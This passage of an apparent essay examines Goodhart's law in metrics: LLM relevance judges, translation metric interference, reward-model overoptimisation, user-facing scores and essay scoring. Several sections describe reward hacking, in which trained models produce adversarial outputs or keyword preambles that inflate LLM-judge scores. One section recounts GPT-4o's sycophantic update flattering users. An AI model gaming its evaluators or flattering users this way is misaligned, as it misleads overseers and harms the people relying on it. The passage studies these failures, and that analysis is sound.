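The winning translation's score keeps rising as the pool of candidates grows, but its quality peaks and then falls sharply. Standard validation would hardly detect the problem, because the garbled texts lower the metric's overall correlation with quality only from 0.60 to 0.56, and nine in ten test sets of 100 translations would contain no garbled texts.

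*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses metrics in general and finds that the effect of optimising one depends on how its errors are distributed. When the errors follow a bell curve, optimising the metric works less well than hoped but does little damage. When very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in true quality, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A developer who plans to select heavily on a metric therefore needs to know how often it makes very large errors.

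### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this.

- In the regressional version, choosing outputs by an imperfect metric also means choosing its errors, like the 16 points in the example. Every inexact metric has this problem.
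- In the extremal version, selection reaches outputs unlike those on which anyone checked the metric. If longer answers were always better in a metric's training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.
- In the causal version, someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
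- In the adversarial version, other people exploit the metric for their own ends. A supplier might tune its system to the city's metric, and students might learn to write for an essay-scoring machine.

The right remedy depends on the mechanism. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional version the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount, as in the calculation above. But no discount estimated from past outputs would protect against the garbled translations, because past outputs contained hardly any of them.

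### When the judge becomes part of the system

*UMBRELA* (June 2024) introduced an open-source tool that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. It also announced that one of that year's tracks at TREC, a series of search evaluations, would use the tool, so entrants could learn in advance what kind of judge would grade their entries.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's grades with those of human assessors on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. The two sets of grades ranked the results so similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89, that the researchers suggested UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments for this purpose.

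Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, partly because of an entry that Clarke's team had designed to exploit the automatic evaluation. The team built it in four steps:

1. It collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 ordinary search runs.
2. It had GPT-4o grade these passages with a published prompt, which was not UMBRELA's own.
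3. It had a language model compare the passages with the highest grades in pairs.
4. It ranked the passages by the results of these comparisons, then by their grades, and broke any remaining ties with the original search rankings.

The entry ranked 5th when scored by UMBRELA and 28th when scored by people. The team did not need to copy UMBRELA exactly, since a similar prompt produced similar mistakes.

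A second entry from the same team, however, used another LLM judge prompt to re-rank the track's baseline results. This moved the baseline from 9th place to 4th with human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. LLM judges can really improve search results, so honest developers have good reason to build them into their systems.

Clarke and Dietz simulated every team re-ranking its results with UMBRELA's own grades. The results generally improved by human judgment, but UMBRELA's rankings of the systems agreed much less with those of human assessors. Among the top 60 systems, the Kendall correlation between the two fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human assessors' grades.

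The figure for the top five is weak evidence, since five systems make only ten pairs and people had judged only 27 queries. The inflated scores are stronger evidence, because any system that sorts its results by the judge's grades will get a nearly perfect score from that judge.

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, explains why this limits what an evaluation can show. He argues that searching and evaluating are the same problem, because both involve predicting which documents are relevant. No system can then score higher than one that reproduces the answer key exactly.

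Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of passages as relevant or irrelevant. A perfect system would agree with it on 90% of passages and appear to be wrong on the rest. A system that is as accurate as the judge but makes independent mistakes would agree on 82%, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. A copy of the judge would score 100%, so a developer who trusted these scores would choose the copy over the perfect system.

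An evaluation therefore has to be better than the system it measures. Thomas and colleagues point out that search researchers used to ensure this by giving the evaluation far more resources. The search engine had less than a second and a few keywords, while human assessors had days and a full description of the task. That advantage disappears when the product and the evaluation use the same model. Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that has information the systems being evaluated lack, such as a model trained on human judgments of the same queries.

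His ceiling also applies to human answer keys, because assessors make mistakes too. Thomas and colleagues argue that banning LLM judges is a false solution, since any evaluation can be imperfect. They recommend improving a metric when systems reach the top of its scale but users are still dissatisfied.

### Translation systems that choose by metric

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for improving and evaluating a system with the same metric or related ones. They had a translation model write 20 versions of each sentence, then used minimum Bayes risk decoding to pick the version that a metric rated as most similar, on average, to the others. The table gives the average scores for English–Chinese. BLEURT is a learned metric like COMET, and chrF is like BLEU but compares characters.

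| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Each learned metric's average was highest for the translations it was used to select, while every other score in the table fell. According to an earlier calibration, people should prefer a new system more than 90% of the time if it gains more than one COMET point. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high when COMET was used to select the translations.

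These scores can't show which metric is right, because chrF and BLEU also penalise good paraphrases. Earlier studies found that people prefer translations chosen with quality metrics to a model's ordinary output, so part of the gain is probably real. However, an entry in the 2024 WMT competition that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics but not in the human ratings, which suggests that the rest of the gain is not an improvement in quality.

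LLM judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, but scores on two other metrics fell, COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or with one of three metrics. The models trained on metric-selected data scored higher on most metrics, including ones not used for filtering. With the most successful filter, BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2. But on each of the three filtering metrics, the model trained on that metric's selections scored highest, so a developer could not have used those metrics to decide which filter was best.

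### Training on a score

Training a model on a metric optimizes that metric more strongly than picking the highest scorer from a pool. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the automated metric is a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train a language model to write answers that get a high reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when language models are optimised against a learned score for too long. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences for up to 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose at first and then fell.

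When they picked the best of n answers, the gain in true quality followed the curve

d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which this benefit shrinks as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

The distance grows slowly with the number of answers, from 1.9 for 100 answers to 2.4 for 1,000. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, it would fall to zero at about five million. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Its formula has log d in place of d inside the brackets, and different values of α and β.

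Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, as the language model produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Regressional effects can't explain it, because under the shrinkage rule quality always rises with the score. The decline was smaller with larger reward models and with those trained on more comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

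These models are old, but researchers are finding similar problems with LLM judges that grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In this account, reward hacking means that training increases the bias.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect hacking. Every 20 training steps, the researchers grade the model's answers to new questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is too generous by a constant amount, its scores are higher throughout training. But a constant bias can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, so that pattern is a sign of hacking.

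The test can miss hacking if the same tricks work on both judges, as happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Researchers trained language models against LLM judges, some of which reasoned before giving a grade. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored well even with a separate gold-standard judge, because they learned to write adversarial outputs, which earn high grades without deserving them. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that relies on an LLM judge. A developer who compared the training judge with either of the others might have concluded that the training had succeeded.

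*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that LLM judges prompted without examples are easy to exploit when developers use their scores as rewards, even in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong.

Similar problems arise without any change to the model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote an AI agent's prompt to raise its scores from an LLM judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. The preamble raised the scores but added no content.

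The same project had adjusted the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of a small subset of the data. On the full set, it agreed on 51.9%. Choosing a judge's prompt by its agreement with people is also selection on a score, and the chosen prompt's agreement rate falls on new data for the same reason that the best translation's score overstates its quality.

### The GPT-4o launch

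On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

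The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, though none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

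OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and now says this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

The people in the A/B test were real users with their own questions, which made them what search researchers call gold assessors, but it did not make their approval independent evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and those ratings were also part of the new reward. If the company used them in this test, the good result partly reflected what the model had learned to produce, much as translations selected with COMET scored high on COMET. A thumbs-up also records how someone feels about an answer at the time, while the harm from bad encouragement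 may appear weeks later. The testers' doubts were vague, but the model had not been trained to please those testers.

OpenAI has promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Trusting the testers is easier to justify in hindsight, though. OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often do, stopping every launch over a vague feeling would hold back many good updates.

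### When optimising a metric works

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had more success. It builds a metric for a new task from a small amount of feedback. A language model proposes criteria, the software adds suitable metrics from a bank of 48 existing ones, and a regression gives the most weight to those that best predict the feedback. In tests on three datasets, the metric's correlation with human feedback stopped improving after about 80 labelled examples.

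Ryan and colleagues then used the method to improve an AI agent that helps simulated airline customers. A program can check whether the agent did what it should, and the result of this check is called a verifiable reward. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 training tasks and fitted their metrics to the verifiable reward from these runs, so this experiment used no human labels. An optimiser then revised the agent's prompt to raise either the metrics or the verifiable reward itself.

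On 25 other tasks, the original agent succeeded 60% of the time. Optimising the verifiable reward raised this to 68%, with a margin of error of 11 points, and optimising the metrics raised it to 72%, with a margin of 6. The difference between the two methods is one task in 25, so the results only support the claim that optimising the metrics worked about as well as optimising the verifiable reward. The improvement over the original agent was statistically significant.

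This result is credible because, in the final test, Ryan and colleagues measured success on new tasks with the verifiable reward rather than the metrics they had optimised. The optimisation pressure was also fairly mild, since the optimiser used about 2,000 runs to revise a prompt and didn't retrain the model. They still advise having experts check the metrics, because a regression on so few examples can pick up accidental patterns. The experiment shows that a metric can help improve a system, provided developers measure the improvement in some other way.

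### Keeping a score informative

A common precaution is to tune a system with one metric and evaluate it with another, but this works only if the two metrics have different errors. In the example of the best of 100 translations, the winner's score contained 16 points of error. If a second metric has errors of the same size that correlate at 0.7 with those of the first, it will show an improvement of about 20 points when the true improvement is 9.

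Pombal and colleagues found little benefit from switching metrics. They measured how well different metrics ranked the WMT entry that used COMET against its competitors, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with people. COMET scored 0.83, and XCOMET and MetricX, two related learned metrics, each scored 0.82. chrF, which is much less similar to COMET, scored 0.60, so an evaluator who wants independence from COMET may have to accept a far worse metric.

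Their remedy is to use several other metrics to predict what the COMET score would have been without interference. For comparisons with the strongest competitors, this raised agreement only from 0.678 to 0.685. Across all competitors, the best of 18 versions of the method reached 0.866, but picking that version after seeing the results is also selection on a score.

Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* does this by removing a random subset of the criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing flaws in the rubric before training. Neither method is likely to stop a trick that raises scores on every criterion, such as a confident tone. Keeping the judge's prompt secret also has limits, since Clarke's team did well with a prompt that only resembled it.

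Developers can also select less aggressively. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) samples from the good translations, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top one. Its evaluation used XCOMET, however, so its evidence may also suffer from interference.

Fresh human ratings are the most direct check, provided people rate the system's current outputs. A modest number can be enough. If ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 of them will estimate the average to within about 2 points, which is enough to tell a 9-point improvement from a 25-point one. Prediction-powered evaluation can further reduce the number of ratings needed if the raters see a random sample of current outputs.

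Repeating the process during training should also help. Under Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels, adds βd log k to the final quality if α and β stay the same from round to round. Splitting the training this way does not reduce the regressional error.

A small random sample can still miss rare but serious failures. If one selected warning in 200 is garbled, a random sample of 100 will contain no garbled warnings about 61% of the time. Raters should therefore also check the outputs with the highest scores and those on which different metrics disagree most, because exploited errors are likely to be concentrated there.

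Human ratings can also fail as OpenAI's user feedback did, if people like an output that serves them badly. The city should ask its supplier which metrics it used to tune the system or choose translations, then repeat the drill with the warnings the supplier now sends.

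## Why developers and users need different things from a score

A second drill would help the city decide whether to keep its supplier, because the supplier and the city's buyer want to know which system is better on average. It would be less help to the official on duty at three in the morning, who has a minute to decide whether to send a fire warning machine-translated from English into a language they can't read. The official needs to know whether that particular translation is safe to send.

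In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish evaluations that compare learning methods from evaluations that predict what will happen when people use a model for a particular purpose. They point out that asking whether a model is good is like asking whether a glass is good. The answer depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for serving wine to one's boss.

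| | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|
| What gets the score | A system, averaged over many outputs | One output |
| Cost of a high score for a harmful output | A slightly inflated average | The harm itself |
| Cost of a low score for a good output | A slightly lower average | A needless check, or no text at all |
| Scale needed | An order of systems | A calibrated probability |
| What the person can check | Sources, references and raters' judgements | Often only whether the output reads well |

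The official can't use a ranking, because even the best of tonight's translations may be dangerous. A calibrated probability would help, meaning that about 5% of the translations given a 5% probability of being harmful are harmful. Let p be that probability, h the damage from sending a harmful warning, and c the damage from the delay while a human translator checks it. If the translator reliably catches errors, a check is worthwhile whenever p × h is greater than c. When a harmful warning does 100 times as much damage as the delay, the official should have any warning with more than a 1% chance of being harmful checked.

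### One metric, used to rank and to warn

A metric might flag 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and leave 90% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). If a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful, the metric would flag 18 of the harmful outputs and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged outputs, or about 16%, would be harmful. The percentage is this low because harmless outputs are so common that wrongly flagging even 10% of them produces most of the flags.

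The flag still helps find harmful warnings. Checking the 116 flagged warnings takes about six checks for each harmful one found, compared with 442 for the other 884. If sending a harmful warning is 100 times as bad as doing a check, the official should check the flagged warnings and send the rest unchecked. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the official should check every warning, flagged or not, because even an unflagged one has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. An official who finds nothing wrong with five out of six flagged warnings may also stop taking the flags seriously.

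A developer can learn much more from the same metric. A rival system with 40 harmful outputs per 1,000 would receive 132 flags on average instead of 116. With 1,000 outputs from each system, counting flags ranks the safer system first about 86% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always does. The false alarms have little effect on the comparison because both systems get nearly the same number.

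That no longer holds if one system's style causes more false alarms, a bias like the one von Däniken and colleagues found in XCOMET. If specificity falls from 90% to 88% on the safer system's outputs, that system gets about 136 flags per 1,000 and ranks second.

Common summary figures don't show the user's problem. The metric in the example classifies 900 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but a metric that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Another popular figure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful output as riskier than a random harmless one. As Hutchinson and colleagues note, it averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a user has to use just one.

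### Too generous or too strict

For someone who acts on a score, errors in one direction usually do more harm than errors in the other. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) studied automatic simplifications of French-language insurance contracts from Quebec. Most readers would accept "vehicle" as a simpler word for "automobile", but the change could alter what a policy covers, because in Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Five law students rated how well 297 simplifications preserved the legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from seven existing metrics and from JUDGEBERT, a metric they had trained.

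Some researchers argue that a metric that scores below human judgement is merely strict, while one that scores above it is "unacceptably permissive". Suppose an insurer publishes every simplified policy clause that scores at least 7, and four of them deserve 8, 7, 6 and 3. If the metric is always one point too high, the insurer publishes the clause that deserves 6, and customers may misunderstand their cover. If the metric is always one point too low, the insurer withholds the clause that deserves 7, and customers have to read the original. Both metrics correlate perfectly with the correct ratings, so correlation can't distinguish between them.

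In one set of tests on text simplification, BERTScore had the highest correlation of the existing metrics, at 0.46, but it overrated 82% of the simplifications. LENS, which was designed for simplified text, had a correlation of 0.38 but overrated only 30%. A developer comparing simplification systems might reasonably prefer BERTScore, while a customer would probably be safer with LENS.

These percentages depend partly on how the researchers converted each metric to a ten-point scale. Subtracting a constant from BERTScore, for example, would reduce its overrating. JUDGEBERT had a correlation of 0.74 and never overrated a simplification, which is surprising because a model trained to match ratings normally errs in both directions. The ratings are also unreliable, since Krippendorff's alpha among the five students was only 0.10. The study is better evidence for checking the direction of errors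 than for using JUDGEBERT.

Evaluators can report both properties. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gives two results for each LLM judge: how similarly it ranks the systems, and what share of answers pass at a fixed threshold of 50 points. It gives the pass rate before and after removing the judge's average difference from human graders.

An overly strict metric isn't always safer than an overly lenient one. If a good translation of a fire warning is withheld because the metric scored it too low, residents who can't read English get no warning.

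### What users can see for themselves

A developer can compare a translation with a reference or ask a bilingual rater. Many users can only see whether the translation reads well, which is a poor guide to whether it is right.

In a pilot study described in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), 89 people in the United States read five machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation, and rated their trust in the system as they went. Only the fourth passage differed between groups. One group saw a fluent but misleading translation, another saw a clumsy one that was closer to the original meaning, and a control group saw a good one. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 in the group that saw the clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 in the group that saw the misleading one, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group.

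Participants barely reacted to the misleading passage even after they had seen the correct version. But the study used only one misleading passage, and the researchers did not check whether people noticed the contradiction. Such errors were also rare, appearing in about 1% of the competition entries from which the passages came. Clumsy wording helps users spot errors even less now that systems write more fluently.

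In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, not the MetricEval group) tested what people do with such errors. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They saw four of her messages, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. In one, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

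Visitors who knew no Spanish, or only some, chose the wrong picture significantly more often when the translation was misleading. Those who knew Spanish well did not, though there were only 36 of them. People's confidence did not differ significantly between good and flawed translations, so it did not help them notice the flawed ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors without good Spanish often relied on a translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they believed it was right.

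The visitors learned after each choice whether it was correct. Those who saw misleading translations were slightly less willing to use the tool again than those whose translations contained harmless errors of meaning (2.90 versus 3.00 on a five-point scale). Ordinary users seldom get such feedback, so someone who misreads a translated notice may never learn that the translation was at fault.

Professionals have the same difficulty. For *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 American clinicians, some of whom used Google Translate as a last resort when they couldn't get an interpreter. One surgeon used it only for Spanish, which the surgeon knew well enough to recognise a wrong translation. A system whose output is mostly good can still make dangerous errors. In earlier research that Deng and colleagues cite, Google Translate turned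 an instruction to stop taking a kidney medicine until after talking to a doctor into a Chinese instruction to keep taking it.

### A verdict or a way to check

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a metric could help doctors in this position. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese translations, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality label based on a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The other 35 saw a backtranslation, the English that Google Translate produced from its own Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and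 how dangerous its errors were.

The researchers penalized confident mistakes more than hesitant ones when scoring the decisions, with a maximum score of 100. The labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, a significant improvement. Backtranslation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be due to chance.

The result was reversed for dangerous translations. One sentence told a patient to take two antibiotics and gave the doses, and the bilingual physicians considered its translation highly risky. In the backtranslation group, 94% rejected it, compared with only 53% in the label group. For a sentence saying that surgeons had drained the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

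Misleading labels are the likely reason. Both translations had the label "The translation retains most of the meaning of the source." Of the nine translations that the bilingual physicians considered at least moderately risky, two had the top label, five had the middle one and only two had the lowest. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs using 125 other sentences. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores above 0.101 got the top label, "consistent with the source", and scores below 0.072 got the lowest, "misses significant parts", so the two cut-offs were only about 0.03 apart.

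A hospital that chose between the aids by average score would choose the labels, but one that cared most about dangerous errors would choose backtranslation. However, translating the text back can add errors or hide them. The experiment covered only one language pair and didn't include patients, so it measured doctors' decisions and not what patients would have understood.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids in an experiment with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review. They then judged each translation again with one of these aids:

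- Error highlights, in which XCOMET marked suspect words in the Spanish text and coloured them by severity.
- A short written assessment of the translation by a language model.
- A backtranslation into English.
- A question-answer table. A language model wrote questions about the English original and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Colours showed whether the two answers matched.

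| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

The tables led to significantly more correct decisions than the highlights or the written assessments, though not significantly more than backtranslation. Highlights were the only aid that did not significantly improve on people's unaided decisions. XCOMET tracks human ratings well, but its highlights were on Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. The written assessments were easy to read, but they led people to abandon correct decisions more often than any other aid did. Participants still found them as helpful as the tables.

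The results favour aids that let people compare two English texts and draw their own conclusions. But fewer than 20 people used each aid, and the table group's confidence matched the correctness of its decisions better than the highlight group's did even before they saw any aid. Ki and colleagues also inserted the errors on purpose, and half of the translations were unsafe, a far higher share than a user would normally see.

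Highlights may not be much more useful to people who know both languages. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of highlighting with 42 professional post-editors, who correct machine translations. Highlights made by people and highlights made by metrics differed only modestly in their effects, so a more accurate metric would probably not have helped these editors much. The language, the subject and the editor's own speed mattered a great deal.

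### How a developer's score becomes a user's assurance

Developers choose the metric, tune their systems to it and publish the result. Buyers and users then see the score but not why the developers chose that metric.

Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who researched or built text-generation systems and surveyed 61. Of those surveyed, 77% evaluated their systems partly to report results in a paper. Only 30% regularly ran evaluations with users of a deployed system (46% of those outside universities and 12% of those within them). One interviewee said they usually try not to think about users.

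Of the respondents who used crowd workers to judge models, 47% usually did so only after a model had done well on automated metrics. A model that users would have preferred could therefore be dropped before anyone had read its output. Half of the respondents considered automated metrics reliable, and 57% regularly used metrics designed for a different task. The sample was small and consisted mostly of researchers, so these figures describe habits of the time, not current practice across the industry.

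Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language and computer vision between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. In 175 of these, researchers tested the model on data from the same distribution as its training data, and only 26 papers included error bars. Such tests are a fair way to compare learning methods, but a buyer can learn little from them about how often a model will fail on the buyer's own data.

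Users can misread a score even when developers publish it in good faith. A developer may publish an average to show that version 5 is better than version 4, and a hospital may read the same average as evidence that version 5 is safe. Commercial incentives make the misreading more likely, because a single high number attracts more buyers than a list of conditions under which the product fails.

The company Workado advertised that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with "98 percent" accuracy. According to a 2025 complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The agency alleged that the tool's model was suited only to academic writing, although Workado had presented it as accurate for ordinary users. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about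 how well such a product works.

A similar dispute arose over AI summaries of hospital records. Pieces Technologies advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The Texas attorney general called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate", while the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, Healthcare Dive reported. They settled in 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

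A hospital could hardly have tested the advertised error rate itself. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, its staff would have to examine about 300,000 summaries without finding a critical error. A doctor who has seen the advertised rate may also feel less need to compare a summary with the patient's record, the one check that would reveal an error in that summary.

### Can one score serve both?

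In principle, better reporting could let a single score serve both developers and users. If a metric gives each output a calibrated probability of being harmful, the average over a system's outputs estimates how often the system produces harmful ones. Developers can rank systems by that average, and users can weigh the probability for one output against the consequences a mistake would have for them. This is a good reason for developers to publish error rates at stated thresholds along with correlations.

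Margins of error would help developers too. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers ran an LLM judge ten times on the same outputs. The uncertainty in its average scores was small enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other, so the researchers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

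Users need more than calibration. If 2% of translations are harmful, a metric that gives every translation a 2% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the official tell which translations are harmful.

Calibration can also fail when harmful outputs become more or less common. If any label below the top one counts as a flag, the metric in the study with physicians flagged seven of the nine risky translations and seven of the other 19, so a flag was right half the time. But Mehandru and colleagues had deliberately chosen error-prone sentences. They cite earlier research in which 8% of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions carried a risk of clinically significant harm. If the metric's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a flag at that rate would be right only about 16% of the time, and a hospital that told its doctors "50%" would greatly overstate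 the risk. Estimates from 28 sentences are rough, but the drop comes mainly from the change in how common harm is.

Making a system safer has the same effect. If a supplier cuts harmful outputs from 20 to 5 per 1,000, the share of correct flags from the metric in the first example falls from 16% to 4%. The metric then raises about 22 false alarms for each correct flag. Someone would have to recalculate the probabilities after every major update.

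Researchers are also trying to estimate how reliable a score is for a single output. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) gives each judgement a set of plausible ratings instead of one number. Across 1,918 observations, the judge and people tended to disagree more when the set was wider (Spearman correlation 0.576). Set width can therefore help decide which outputs a person should check first, but many scores with narrow sets will still be wrong.

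Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that even a majority vote among LLM judges does not guarantee a reliable verdict on any one item. They propose a risk score that needs no human labels and is better at finding cases where the judges agree but are wrong. An official who saw only a unanimous vote would have no reason to suspect an error.

Even a well-calibrated probability may be less useful to the official than something they can check. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, the tables that worked best contained no quality score. The city could use average scores to help choose its supplier, then give the official a question-answer table for each warning. If the answer to "What should residents do?" is "leave the building" in the original and "stay indoors" in the backtranslation, the official can see that something is wrong without knowing the language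 or the metric.

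## Automated essay scoring as a test of the theory

A pupil whose essay was marked by a machine is in a weaker position than the official with the fire warning, who can check the translation for errors before sending it. The pupil gets the mark weeks later, usually has no way to check it, and may have to take a remedial class because of it.

Essay scoring is also unusually well documented. Testing companies and education departments have published how they train scoring engines, how they approve them and how often people disagree with them. Reporters have followed what happened to pupils and schools afterwards. These records make it possible to examine real cases and ask, as Messick did, whether a harm comes from a fault in the measure or from the policy built on it.

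### How an engine learns to mark

Developers begin with essays that people have marked against a rubric. Traditionally, language specialists then write software that measures features of an essay, such as grammar, style and organisation, and a statistical model finds the weights for these features that best predict the human marks (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024, *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*). The e-rater engine of the Educational Testing Service (ETS) works this way. Other engines use thousands of short word sequences, or numbers from inside a language model. It is hard to tell which qualities of the writing earned a mark from these engines, so the case for them depends more heavily on the human marks used to build them.

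Texas uses both an automated scoring engine and human raters for its STAAR tests, which pupils take every year from third grade into high school. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, two raters each mark an essay from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions, such as spelling and grammar, and the pupil receives the sum, up to 10 points. The agency's contractor trained one model to predict the first rater's marks and another to predict the second rater's, then combined them. It held back 15% of the marked essays to test the result. The contractor first trained the engine on essays from earlier field tests, then retrained it on roughly 2,500 to 8,100 essays per question from the live test, so that its marks would reflect how pupils wrote and raters marked that spring.

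An engine trained this way imitates its raters' scores. If the raters score an unusual but good essay too low, the engine probably will too, and its agreement with them will still look excellent.

### When is an engine good enough?

Testing programmes commonly use thresholds from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer:

- The quadratic weighted kappa between engine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
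- It should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
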